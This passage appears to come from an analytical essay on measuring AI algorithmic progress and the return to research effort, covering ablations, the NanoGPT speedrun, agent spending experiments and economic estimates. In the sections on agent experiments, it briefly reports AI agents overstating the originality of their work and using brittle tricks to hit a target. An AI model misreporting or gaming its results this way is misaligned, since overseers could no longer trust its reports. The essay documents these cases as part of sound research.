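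The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold. Developers may have worked especially hard on mathematics, or tuned their models to the tests. Shah suggested that such tuning may also affect Scher's figures, since newer models have had more opportunity to train for the benchmarks in the index.

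Estimates that agree can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known figures of about 3-fold or 4-fold a year describe different things. One is the eight-month halving time, which the essay attributes largely to using a few old innovations at larger scale. Another is the falling cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance. The third is a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which, the essay suggests, counts some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips, the share of its computing capacity in use might fall from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers bring it back to 60. Someone might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although the company is only getting the computation it paid for.

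### Staff and computing grew exponentially too

Capability on the scale used by Ho and colleagues has risen almost in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year among leading models. The method behind the scale uses no information about dates or computation, so the straight line is not built into it. Although the trend looks like a law of elapsed time, about half of the slope comes from growth in training computation. According to Epoch AI, the training computation of leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, which adds 0.27 units a year with k at 0.168. Better algorithms add about 0.30, bringing the total to 0.57, close to the observed slope.

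Nearly half of this smooth trend exists because companies kept paying for bigger training runs, and progress would have slowed if they had stopped. The question is whether the other half depends on research effort in the same way.

Research effort grew fast enough. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts yearly staff growth at 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for Google DeepMind. Tadepalli uses about 2.4-fold a year for leading laboratories since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Spending on computing is growing faster still, 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

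These figures are imperfect measures of research. Companies also spend on computing to serve customers, and Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many OpenAI employees are in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate research computing and labour specifically, but for only four laboratories, from 2014 to 2024.

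*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses continuous growth rates of about 1.3 a year for laboratories' computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, effort grew at about 1.15 a year, or 3.2-fold each year, while efficiency grew about 3-fold. With growth this steady, Sahal's equivalence makes it very hard to tell whether efficiency follows research effort or elapsed time.

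Such fast growth would probably make it easier to tell the two laws apart in AI than in most industries, if efficiency estimates were precise enough. At a rate of 1.15, about two thirds of all the research ever done took place in the past year, so cumulative effort responds quickly when yearly effort changes. By the damping formula given earlier, the growth of cumulative effort would fluctuate about 72 percent as much as the growth of yearly effort, compared with 22 percent for an industry growing at 0.1 a year.

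Estimates of AI efficiency gains are not precise enough to reliably detect a change in the rate of progress. Suppose the growth rate of research effort doubled, and the cumulative-effort law predicted that yearly efficiency gains would rise from 1.7-fold to 2.9-fold. We could easily miss even that large a change if the estimates from before and after it were both as uncertain as the original one for language models, whose 95 percent interval runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

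There are some signs that progress has sped up. The estimates rise from 1.7-fold a year for image recognition in the 2010s to between 6-fold and 10-fold for recent language models. Amodei, who guessed 4-fold, also thought progress had accelerated since 2020. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly rise in capability nearly doubled around April 2024. A cumulative law predicts faster progress after laboratories began hiring more quickly, but a time-indexed law with a constant rate can't explain an acceleration.

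This evidence favours effort only slightly. The older and newer estimates measure different skills and different stages of training, and reasoning models arrived during 2024. The test for a change in slope also falsely detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average when Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration. The sharper breaks in trend during 2026 are more informative because research effort changed by much more.

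Published models can show that efficiency improved several-fold a year while research effort also grew several-fold a year. That is a reasonable basis for forecasting as long as effort keeps growing at a similar pace, but it gives very little information about how much progress would have occurred with half the researchers or ten times as many. A larger collection of models would narrow the range of estimates without solving this problem, because the new models would come from the same period of rapid growth. To address selection bias, Whitfill proposes experiments that assign computing or algorithms at random. Similar experiments with research effort could help separate the effects of effort and time.

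## Controlled training and research-spending experiments

Anyone with enough chips can still train a model using methods from 2017, so researchers can build two models that differ in one respect and measure how much computation the difference saves, instead of inferring it from published models that differ in dozens of ways. Experiments on research itself are harder because they require a search for improvements under a known budget. A few now exist, and in most of them AI agents do the searching.

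### Taking innovations out one at a time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They replaced one component at a time, usually with an older alternative, retrained the model, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

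| Change | Saving in computation |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| The AdamW training procedure instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67× |
| A newer way of marking word positions (rotary encoding) | 1.44× |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| Simpler rescaling (RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation) | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | Under 1.05× |

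None of these changes doubled efficiency, and multiplying the savings together exaggerates their joint effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to approximate the 2017 transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one, not the 3.55 times expected from the separate measurements. Removing one part from a system built around it makes the part look more valuable than it was when first added.

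They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced. The combined saving was 7.9-fold at this small scale. They did not test better data, better ways of splitting text into units, or "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each word. Adding published estimates for these three improvements brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

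### Gains that grow with the training run

Most of the missing factor may come from inventions that save proportionally more computation in bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to about 20 million. At a loss that small runs could reach, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At a lower loss, which required more computation, it was 29 times as efficient. They estimate that it was about 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017 training runs.

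The transformer is a *scale-dependent innovation*, a method whose efficiency gain grows with the size of the training run. On the fitted curves, its advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles each time the LSTM's training computation rises tenfold.

A simplified example shows how this affects measurements of progress. Suppose a new method needs as much computation as the old one in a run of 1 unit, but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. It then gives a twofold saving in a 10-unit run and a 64-fold saving in a million-unit run. Now suppose that nobody invents anything else for ten years, while training budgets grow fourfold a year, from 1 unit to about a million. Although research stopped at the start, efficiency measured against the old method rises steadily by about 50 percent a year, while efficiency measured against the new method stays constant.

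Gundlach and colleagues find the same ambiguity with real methods. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

The second scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most additional computation into bigger models. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the computation would train a model about 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. This is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model that demonstrated it. The old rule becomes less efficient as training runs grow, because it moves the model further from the right balance.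 Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published equations rather than by training models, and they assumed that developers had been following the old rule, which is unknown for many models.

Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain and the rebalancing gives 3.7-fold. Everything else contributes 2.6-fold, and together the gains multiply to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The combined gain is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the original study, and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

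Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growth in computing, rather than time, may explain most measured algorithmic progress. That would count against both the elapsed-time law and the cumulative-research law. Training budgets grew about 4.1-fold a year, so one invention from 2017 could keep producing gains at a steady rate for years without further research. A chart of those gains would resemble Moore's law, but they would depend on companies continuing to spend on chips. A developer that hired ten times as many researchers but kept its training runs the same size would get none of these gains, contrary to a cumulative-research law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers this dependence on scale part of a plausible argument either for or against a software-only takeoff, depending on the rest of one's model.

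### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The 2023 figure is for training runs more than 10,000 times larger than any in the experiments, and it depends heavily on the slopes of the two curves. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured small-scale performance fixed and changed the difference in slope by 25 percent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. I think the result is good evidence that scale dependence matters a lot, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total gain.

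The LSTM's curve may also be too pessimistic. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the LSTM's gap with the transformer. Their list of innovations is short and stops in 2023, before reasoning models. They also ran no experiments on training data.

A deeper problem is that researchers chose what to look for. While budgets were growing fourfold a year, they had little reason to look for methods that helped only in small runs, because those methods would soon have been obsolete. Had budgets stayed flat, the same people would probably have worked on improving small runs. Retraining models with old methods can measure how much each method helps at a given scale, but it can't show which methods people would have invented under different conditions.

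### Old recipes and new data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied the training data as well. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. They then trained models on different pairings of the two, so a 2019 recipe might be used with 2025 data or the reverse. They compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text.

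With 10^19 operations of training, newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold over the period and newer recipes 3.7-fold. The gains were mostly independent, and their product is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

The gain from data is much larger than the threefold limit that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier work. Scale might explain part of the difference. The earlier comparison used training runs 10 to 1,000 times larger, and Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. If so, better data helps most in small runs, unlike the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The choice of tests could also matter, since a filter that favours textbook-like pages may particularly improve results on multiple-choice questions.

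Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within the chips' memory, and small-scale comparisons don't measure that benefit.

Better data still takes research effort. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer collections draw on much more of the web, and their builders use trained classifiers to select text that improves a model. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test such filters by training on different selections and comparing the results. More effort might therefore bring these gains sooner. But people can filter a fixed stock of text only so well, and the experiment did not address whether AI-written text can extend that stock.

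### The NanoGPT speedrun

The experiments so far measure what past research achieved, but not how much research it took. The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer to measuring both. It is a public contest to train a small language model, originally the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Every record comes with its code, so others can see what changed and often where the idea came from. Because the contest measures training time rather than arithmetic operations, it also rewards engineering that keeps the chips busy.

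METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the records up to March 2026. By then, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on the same hardware. This bears on the objection about what researchers choose to look for, because people who set out to improve a small training run found many improvements, including the Muon optimiser, which developers later used in very large models such as Kimi K2.

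Training became about 14 times faster in the first eight months but only about 2.3 times faster in the next fifteen, so a constant yearly rate of progress fits badly. A simple count of the contestants' work doesn't fit much better. METR later estimated that each 1 percent improvement cost about $200 of labour in the early period and about $2,500 afterwards.

Early contestants mostly imported or adapted techniques that others had already published, so the hours spent on the contest itself left out most of the work behind their records. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an original invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Across the whole contest, METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, 3.0-fold to adapted ones and 1.6-fold to inventions. This is a small-scale example of the spillover problem, and it would make any estimate from the contest's full history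 misleading.

In the later period, the work needed for a 1 percent improvement stayed surprisingly stable while training time fell from about 3 minutes to 1.5. The diminishing-returns exponent β in Jones's equation was therefore close to 0. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the evidence is thin. It consists of interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the hours behind each change, based on reading the code. One contributor reported spending 40 hours on a record that the model estimated had taken about 7. If β was near 0, steady work alone could have made progress appear to follow elapsed time.

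Humans made nearly all the gains. Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of them deep. One agent replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 percent. Another noticed that the software had been silently ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months. Recent human records were often modest too, so four examples aren't enough to establish that agents' ideas are shallower than people's.

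### What $10,000 of agent research buys

In July 2026 METR ran the contest as a spending experiment. Each of six AI models started from the 78th record of 85.56 seconds and had up to five days and $10,000, which covered computing and the model's own running costs. METR then reran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that are fast by luck.

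The results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared on retesting. Claude Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5 percent, and GPT-5.5 made one of about 1 percent. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4 percent.

METR summarises such results with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets and the human on larger ones. The six horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The agents' progress slowed as they spent more, but the newer models kept improving into the thousands of dollars. Each doubling of their spending brought a roughly similar gain, so going from $2,000 to $4,000 helped about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

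The human side of this comparison is an extrapolation that assumes the recent cost of progress would continue. Nobody tested what a person could do with $10,000 and the same starting code. The horizon for Opus 4.8 rises to $14,400 if a 1 percent improvement costs $10,000 of human work, and falls to $120 if it costs $1,000. The human figure also leaves out computing, while experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. METR thinks its setup wasted a lot of that money, but doubts that a cheaper setup would have led the agents to much larger improvements.

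The contest's maintainer estimated that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some were brittle tricks, such as stopping as soon as the model reached the target loss.

### Why a second agent adds so little

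If $1,000 of agent work beats $1,000 of human work, it seems that a company should simply buy more of it. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may fail. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Let h be the share of apples within its reach. If people and agents spend x_H and x_A, and find unpicked apples at rates r_H and r_A, then

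apples remaining = h · exp(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) · exp(−r_H x_H)

Both kinds of picker deplete the low apples in the first term, but only people deplete the high ones in the second.

For example, a tree might have 100 apples, 30 of them within the robot's reach. For each $1,000 spent, a person finds a tenth of all the remaining apples, and the robot finds half of the remaining apples it can reach.

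| Budget | Apples picked by a person alone | Apples picked by the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10 | 15 |
| $2,000 | 19 | 22.5 |
| $3,000 | 27 | 26 |
| $10,000 | 65 | 30 |

The expenditure horizon is a little under $3,000. After $10,000 of spending, the robot has picked nearly everything it can reach, and a second identical robot would find almost nothing. A person who takes over at that point still finds a tenth of the remaining apples per $1,000. The best plan is therefore to use the robot first and then go back to paying people.

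In this model, progress jumps with each new generation of agents, then returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work on a well-optimised algorithm, and stress that running the agent twice does not double this value. An agent's horizon also shrinks if other agents have already worked on the problem, but not if only people have.

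The model fits the broad shape of METR's results, although the newer agents slowed down more gradually than a fixed ceiling implies. It also omits some things that could make agents more useful. For instance, a human discovery may open up new work that agents can do, and a person and an agent may get more done together than either would alone. METR's experiment tested only agents working by themselves.

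Newer generations of models also make more original changes. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition, where Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings while Claude Fable introduced changes of its own. The AI company Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how well they interpreted noisy results, but none of its runs produced a fundamentally new method.

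### Can an agent invent a training method?

A speedrun rewards many small improvements, so it may not measure the ability to produce a single large one. Epoch AI tested that ability more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a strong, recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

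Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Sol seems to have copied existing techniques to produce it. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, and both write-ups overstated the work's originality. A laboratory using such agents would need people to check everything, which reduces how much research effort the agents add.

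Newer models that had probably seen the paper also fell short. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. Having the idea was therefore not enough, because implementing it was also difficult.

The test covers only one invention, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human method is a published success, but many human teams given 3,000 hours of chip time would also have found nothing, and a fairer comparison would include those failures. Still, as in the speedrun, thousands of dollars of additional agent work produced little improvement.

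### Counting agents as researchers

These experiments make it hard to measure research effort as a single number when AI systems do some of the work. In Jones's equation, a unit of research effort R is worth the same whether a person or an AI system supplies it. In the apple-picking model, however, a dollar of agent work may be worth several dollars of human work at first and almost nothing later.

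On METR's figures, the $10,000 spent on Opus 4.8 produced about as much as $3,750 of human labour, and the next $10,000 would presumably have produced less. If a laboratory began matching every dollar of its researchers' pay with a dollar for agents like this, an analyst who added up the spending would conclude that research effort had doubled. Progress would speed up briefly and then return to nearly its old pace, so the analyst might conclude that the parallelisation exponent λ was close to 0 and that progress followed elapsed time. The error would come from using spending to measure effort. It could run in the opposite direction after a new model arrived, because the same spending on agents would suddenly be worth more.

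If algorithmic progress did not speed up after millions of AI agents were added, that would be weak evidence that progress follows elapsed time, unless the agents could do the same range of work as human researchers. Counting completed research tasks, weighted by how long they take a skilled person, would measure research effort better than counting agents or dollars. Even that measure would not distinguish the thousandth small adjustment from an idea like the Muon optimizer.

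### Experiments on research effort itself

In a 2025 call for experiments, Ho and Whitfill proposed measuring how much software progress comes from data and testing whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones. Patel and Han have since begun to study the first question, and scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly address the second. Ho and Whitfill's most useful proposal for separating effort from time is to assign computing budgets to researchers at random, regardless of past success, and measure how much each group innovates. METR suggests a similar comparison between people working with and without AI help, but expects it to be difficult to organise.

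A variation on the random-budget experiment could estimate λ. Some teams would get ten times the usual staff and computing for one month, while others would get the usual amount for ten months, so both groups would put in the same total effort. If λ is 1, they should make the same progress. With β near 0, as it seemed to be in the later speedrun, the one-month teams would make about a third as much progress (measured in logarithms) if λ is 0.5, and a tenth as much if λ is 0, meaning that only elapsed time matters.

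The speedrun would suit this design because testing an idea there takes minutes. The results might not carry over to the largest models, where a test can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that experiments at that scale need as much computing as a leading developer's training runs, so very few organisations could run them.

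## Estimates of the return to research effort in software and AI

Nobody has yet run a large experiment that deliberately varies research effort, so estimates of its return come from historical records. Several studies compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort in software, and a few do so for AI itself. Most estimate r, the long-run return to research. Whether r is above 1 is important because it determines whether progress keeps accelerating in simple models where research is fully automated and the stock of chips is fixed.

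### Dividing one growth rate by another

If efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, each has a continuous growth rate of the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10, so r is 1. If efficiency tripled each year but effort only doubled, effort's growth rate would be about 0.69 and r would be about 1.6.

The table repeats the calculation under other assumptions. A threefold gain is close to the usual estimate for pretraining. Tenfold is Anson Ho's guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, for the whole training process.

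| Yearly growth in effort | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | r if efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 2-fold | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 4-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 |

One could defend any figure from twofold to fourfold for the growth of effort at leading AI laboratories, depending on whether one counts staff or computing. So r could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.3, before considering statistical error.

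If efficiency tripled only because time passed, and laboratories happened to triple their effort over the same period, the calculation would still give r = 1, by Sahal's equivalence. Such an estimate relies on the assumption that effort drives progress, so it can't be used as evidence for that assumption.

The method can also give a wrong estimate when effort does matter, because it assumes that the field is growing steadily. In a young field, the running total of research grows quickly even if yearly effort is constant, because the total after two years is twice the total after one. Dividing the growth rates attributes this early progress to growth in yearly effort, which makes r too high. Erdil and colleagues show that the error is small when the parallelisation exponent λ is large but can be serious when λ is small. To avoid this error, they fit Jones's equation, with random noise added,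 to a field's whole history.

### Eleven years of chess-engine tests

Few fields have a detailed enough history to estimate the return to research effort. The best one Erdil and colleagues found was Stockfish, an open-source chess program, with 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Its developers estimate how much each new version raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. They have also measured how much the rating rises when the program gets more computing time. Erdil and colleagues can therefore convert each improvement into an equivalent increase in computing time, with a gain of about 99 Elo points counting as a doubling of efficiency.

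They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes to Stockfish. A major contributor to Stockfish recommended this measure. It is unusually good for the field, though it reflects computing more than thought. A developer who spends a month on one clever idea and tests it once adds less measured effort than someone who tries ten small adjustments in an afternoon.

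Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, so simple division gives an r of about 2.4. The full model gives an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, and puts λ at 0.39 and the diminishing-returns exponent β at 0.48. With those values, the growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year in the long run. Stockfish improved nearly three times as fast, which in this model means it hadn't yet slowed to its long-run pace.

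The data also include a sudden jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. To account for it, Erdil and colleagues used random noise that allows occasional large jumps. They found that the choice of noise substantially affects the estimates of λ, β and r, even between versions that look nearly the same. The standard error of 0.15 doesn't include this uncertainty.

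Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work for general readers, gives the most weight to the Stockfish estimate because its data are the best. It treats the estimate as weak evidence against runaway progress, if AI research resembles chess-engine research. That resemblance is far from certain, and the estimate is little more than one standard error from an r of 1.

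### Four fields with one growth rate each

For computer vision and three other fields, including SAT solving and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured effort by counting the different authors who had published on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic papers. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under constraints.

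The table gives growth as continuous rates, so 0.69 means doubling every year. For the four fields listed below Stockfish, the growth of effort is calculated from the published doubling time and the simple ratio.

| Field | Growth of efficiency | Growth of effort | r by simple division | r from the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
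| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 (90% interval 0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

One growth rate can't determine the several unknowns in Jones's equation, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. This method starts with a range of plausible values, the *prior*, and narrows it using the data. Their prior for r was wide, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, but a single observation narrowed it considerably.

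Some of that narrowing comes from the prior, which Erdil and colleagues set up so that efficiency and effort would typically both grow exponentially. Simple division works under that condition, so it isn't surprising that the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning are so close to the simple ratios. They warn that they had too little data to check whether the model fitted, and that the results are sensitive to the prior and to the measure of effort.

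The SAT estimate of 3.54 is the highest of the five and the only one whose interval excludes 1, but it should probably get very little weight because nobody directly measured the efficiency growth behind it. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware efficiency had doubled every two years, as in the classic version of Moore's law. They gave algorithms the same rate because Fichte, Hecher and Szeider had found in a 2020 paper that better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware.

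The efficiency figures also measure different things. The vision figure measures the computation needed to train a model, while the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice a program needs to learn a game. Epoch AI points out that a model of automated research requires a measure of how efficiently a finished AI system can do research, which neither figure quite provides.

### From other software to AI

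Eth and Davidson started from these figures in their 2025 report for Forethought and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In an earlier survey of many kinds of algorithm, the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28 percent a year. Programming jobs and computer-science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. The ratio of the two rates gives an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson advise treating with special caution.

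They then raised their estimate of r for AI for two reasons. They thought that better ways of using a trained model, which multiply the gains from better training, might increase r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities missed by efficiency measures might double it again. Their best guess was an r of about 1 to 4. Both adjustments are judgement calls and may be too large, because they add gains to the numerator of r without adding the research effort behind those gains to the denominator.

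All of these figures come from years when computing power was growing fast. Eth and Davidson cut their range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, where researchers can't keep running more or larger experiments. Researchers may also have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware, which fixed hardware would end. To gauge this effect, Davidson suggests looking at OpenAI's AlexNet study, which held accuracy fixed and found a doubling time of 16 months, compared with nine months in the study that Erdil and colleagues used. With the same growth in effort, the slower rate lowers the simple ratio for vision from 1.45 to about 0.8.

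The gap is larger for language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, results from Gundlach and colleagues imply pretraining gains of about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If effort tripled every year, r would be 0.8 at large scale and 0.4 at small scale. Estimates from a period of rapid growth in computing are therefore a poor guide to what would happen without that growth.

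Later estimates fall inside Eth and Davidson's ranges. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 and call the uncertainty substantial. Values below 1 are quite possible. Counts of academic papers miss much of the research inside companies, and counts of company staff miss the academic research that companies build on. A count that starts from almost nothing, as company staff did, also tends to grow faster, which lowers the estimate of r.

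### How Cunningham and colleagues arrive at 1

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated the return to research effort, r, specifically for AI laboratories and got r ≈ 1. They took their figure for efficiency growth, a threefold gain per year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They calculated the growth of effort by averaging the growth rates of human researchers, experimental computing and computing for AI assistants, weighting each by its share of research spending.

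The weights come from a standard argument in economics. Suppose a company spends three times as much on experiments as on researchers. If it is getting the most research for its money, a 1 percent increase in experiments should add three times as much research as a 1 percent increase in researchers. Otherwise it could get more research by moving money from one to the other. Companies may misjudge this, in which case the spending shares reflect only what their managers believe about the value of each input.

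The spending shares are mostly unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues did not need them. They assumed that the number of researchers and the amount of experimental computing both triple every year, and a weighted average of two equal growth rates is the same whatever the weights. They based the researcher figure on estimates that headcounts at leading laboratories grew twofold to threefold a year. For experimental computing, they used the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, about 3.3-fold a year, which is a fairly loose proxy for what laboratories spend on experiments.

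Cunningham and colleagues left out the growth of computing for AI assistants because they reasoned that it was probably still a small part of spending, and because their efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before the surge in such computing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The omission makes sense for 2024, but it would matter now. If AI assistants took 10 percent of research spending and their computing grew 100-fold in a year, effort would grow at a rate of about 1.45 instead of 1.10. Unless efficiency also grew faster, r would fall from 1 to about 0.76.

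Their value, given without a margin of error, is best treated as a round number for a period when efficiency and effort were both roughly tripling. Replacing the threefold efficiency gain with Ho's tenfold guess would raise r to 2.1, a much bigger change than any likely correction to the staff figures would produce. Chan and colleagues want laboratories to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would at least settle the effort side of the calculation.

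### Can thinking replace experiments?

Measuring research effort as a single number leaves out how researchers and computing combine, which is disputed. Labour and computing grew together in the historical data, so an estimate of r, the return to research effort, from that data doesn't show what labour could do alone. This matters for automated research, which would multiply labour while the computing for experiments grew much more slowly.

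Suppose labour counts for a third of effort and computing for two thirds. The simplest formula with those weights makes effort proportional to labour^(1/3) × computing^(2/3), so ten times the labour with the same computing gives only about 2.2 times the effort. The increase is bigger if extra labour can easily make up for missing experiments, but there may be hardly any increase if every idea needs its own large experiment.

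The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily computing and staff can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a company that minimizes costs raises its ratio of computing to staff when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing. When σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions. When σ is above 1, each can replace the other fairly easily, and adding more of one keeps contributing to progress even if the other is held constant.

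Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic equation is

log(computing per employee) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of computing)

Over the period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, which suggests that people and computing are good substitutes.

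They then measured computing in experiments nearly as large as the laboratory's biggest training run, instead of in single operations. Operations kept getting cheaper, but the biggest runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. If staff could easily have replaced these experiments, laboratories should have shifted their spending towards staff. Laboratories shifted it towards computing instead, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it means that extra labour adds almost nothing without more large experiments.

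| Version of the analysis | σ with raw computing | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to reduce reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every version. That seems generous, because the raw-computing estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1. The low estimates for near-frontier experiments are more consistent, but they depend on a very strong assumption. The laboratories don't publish their research computing, so Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant.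 It also puts the same training-computing series on both sides of the regression, which helps explain the very close fit.

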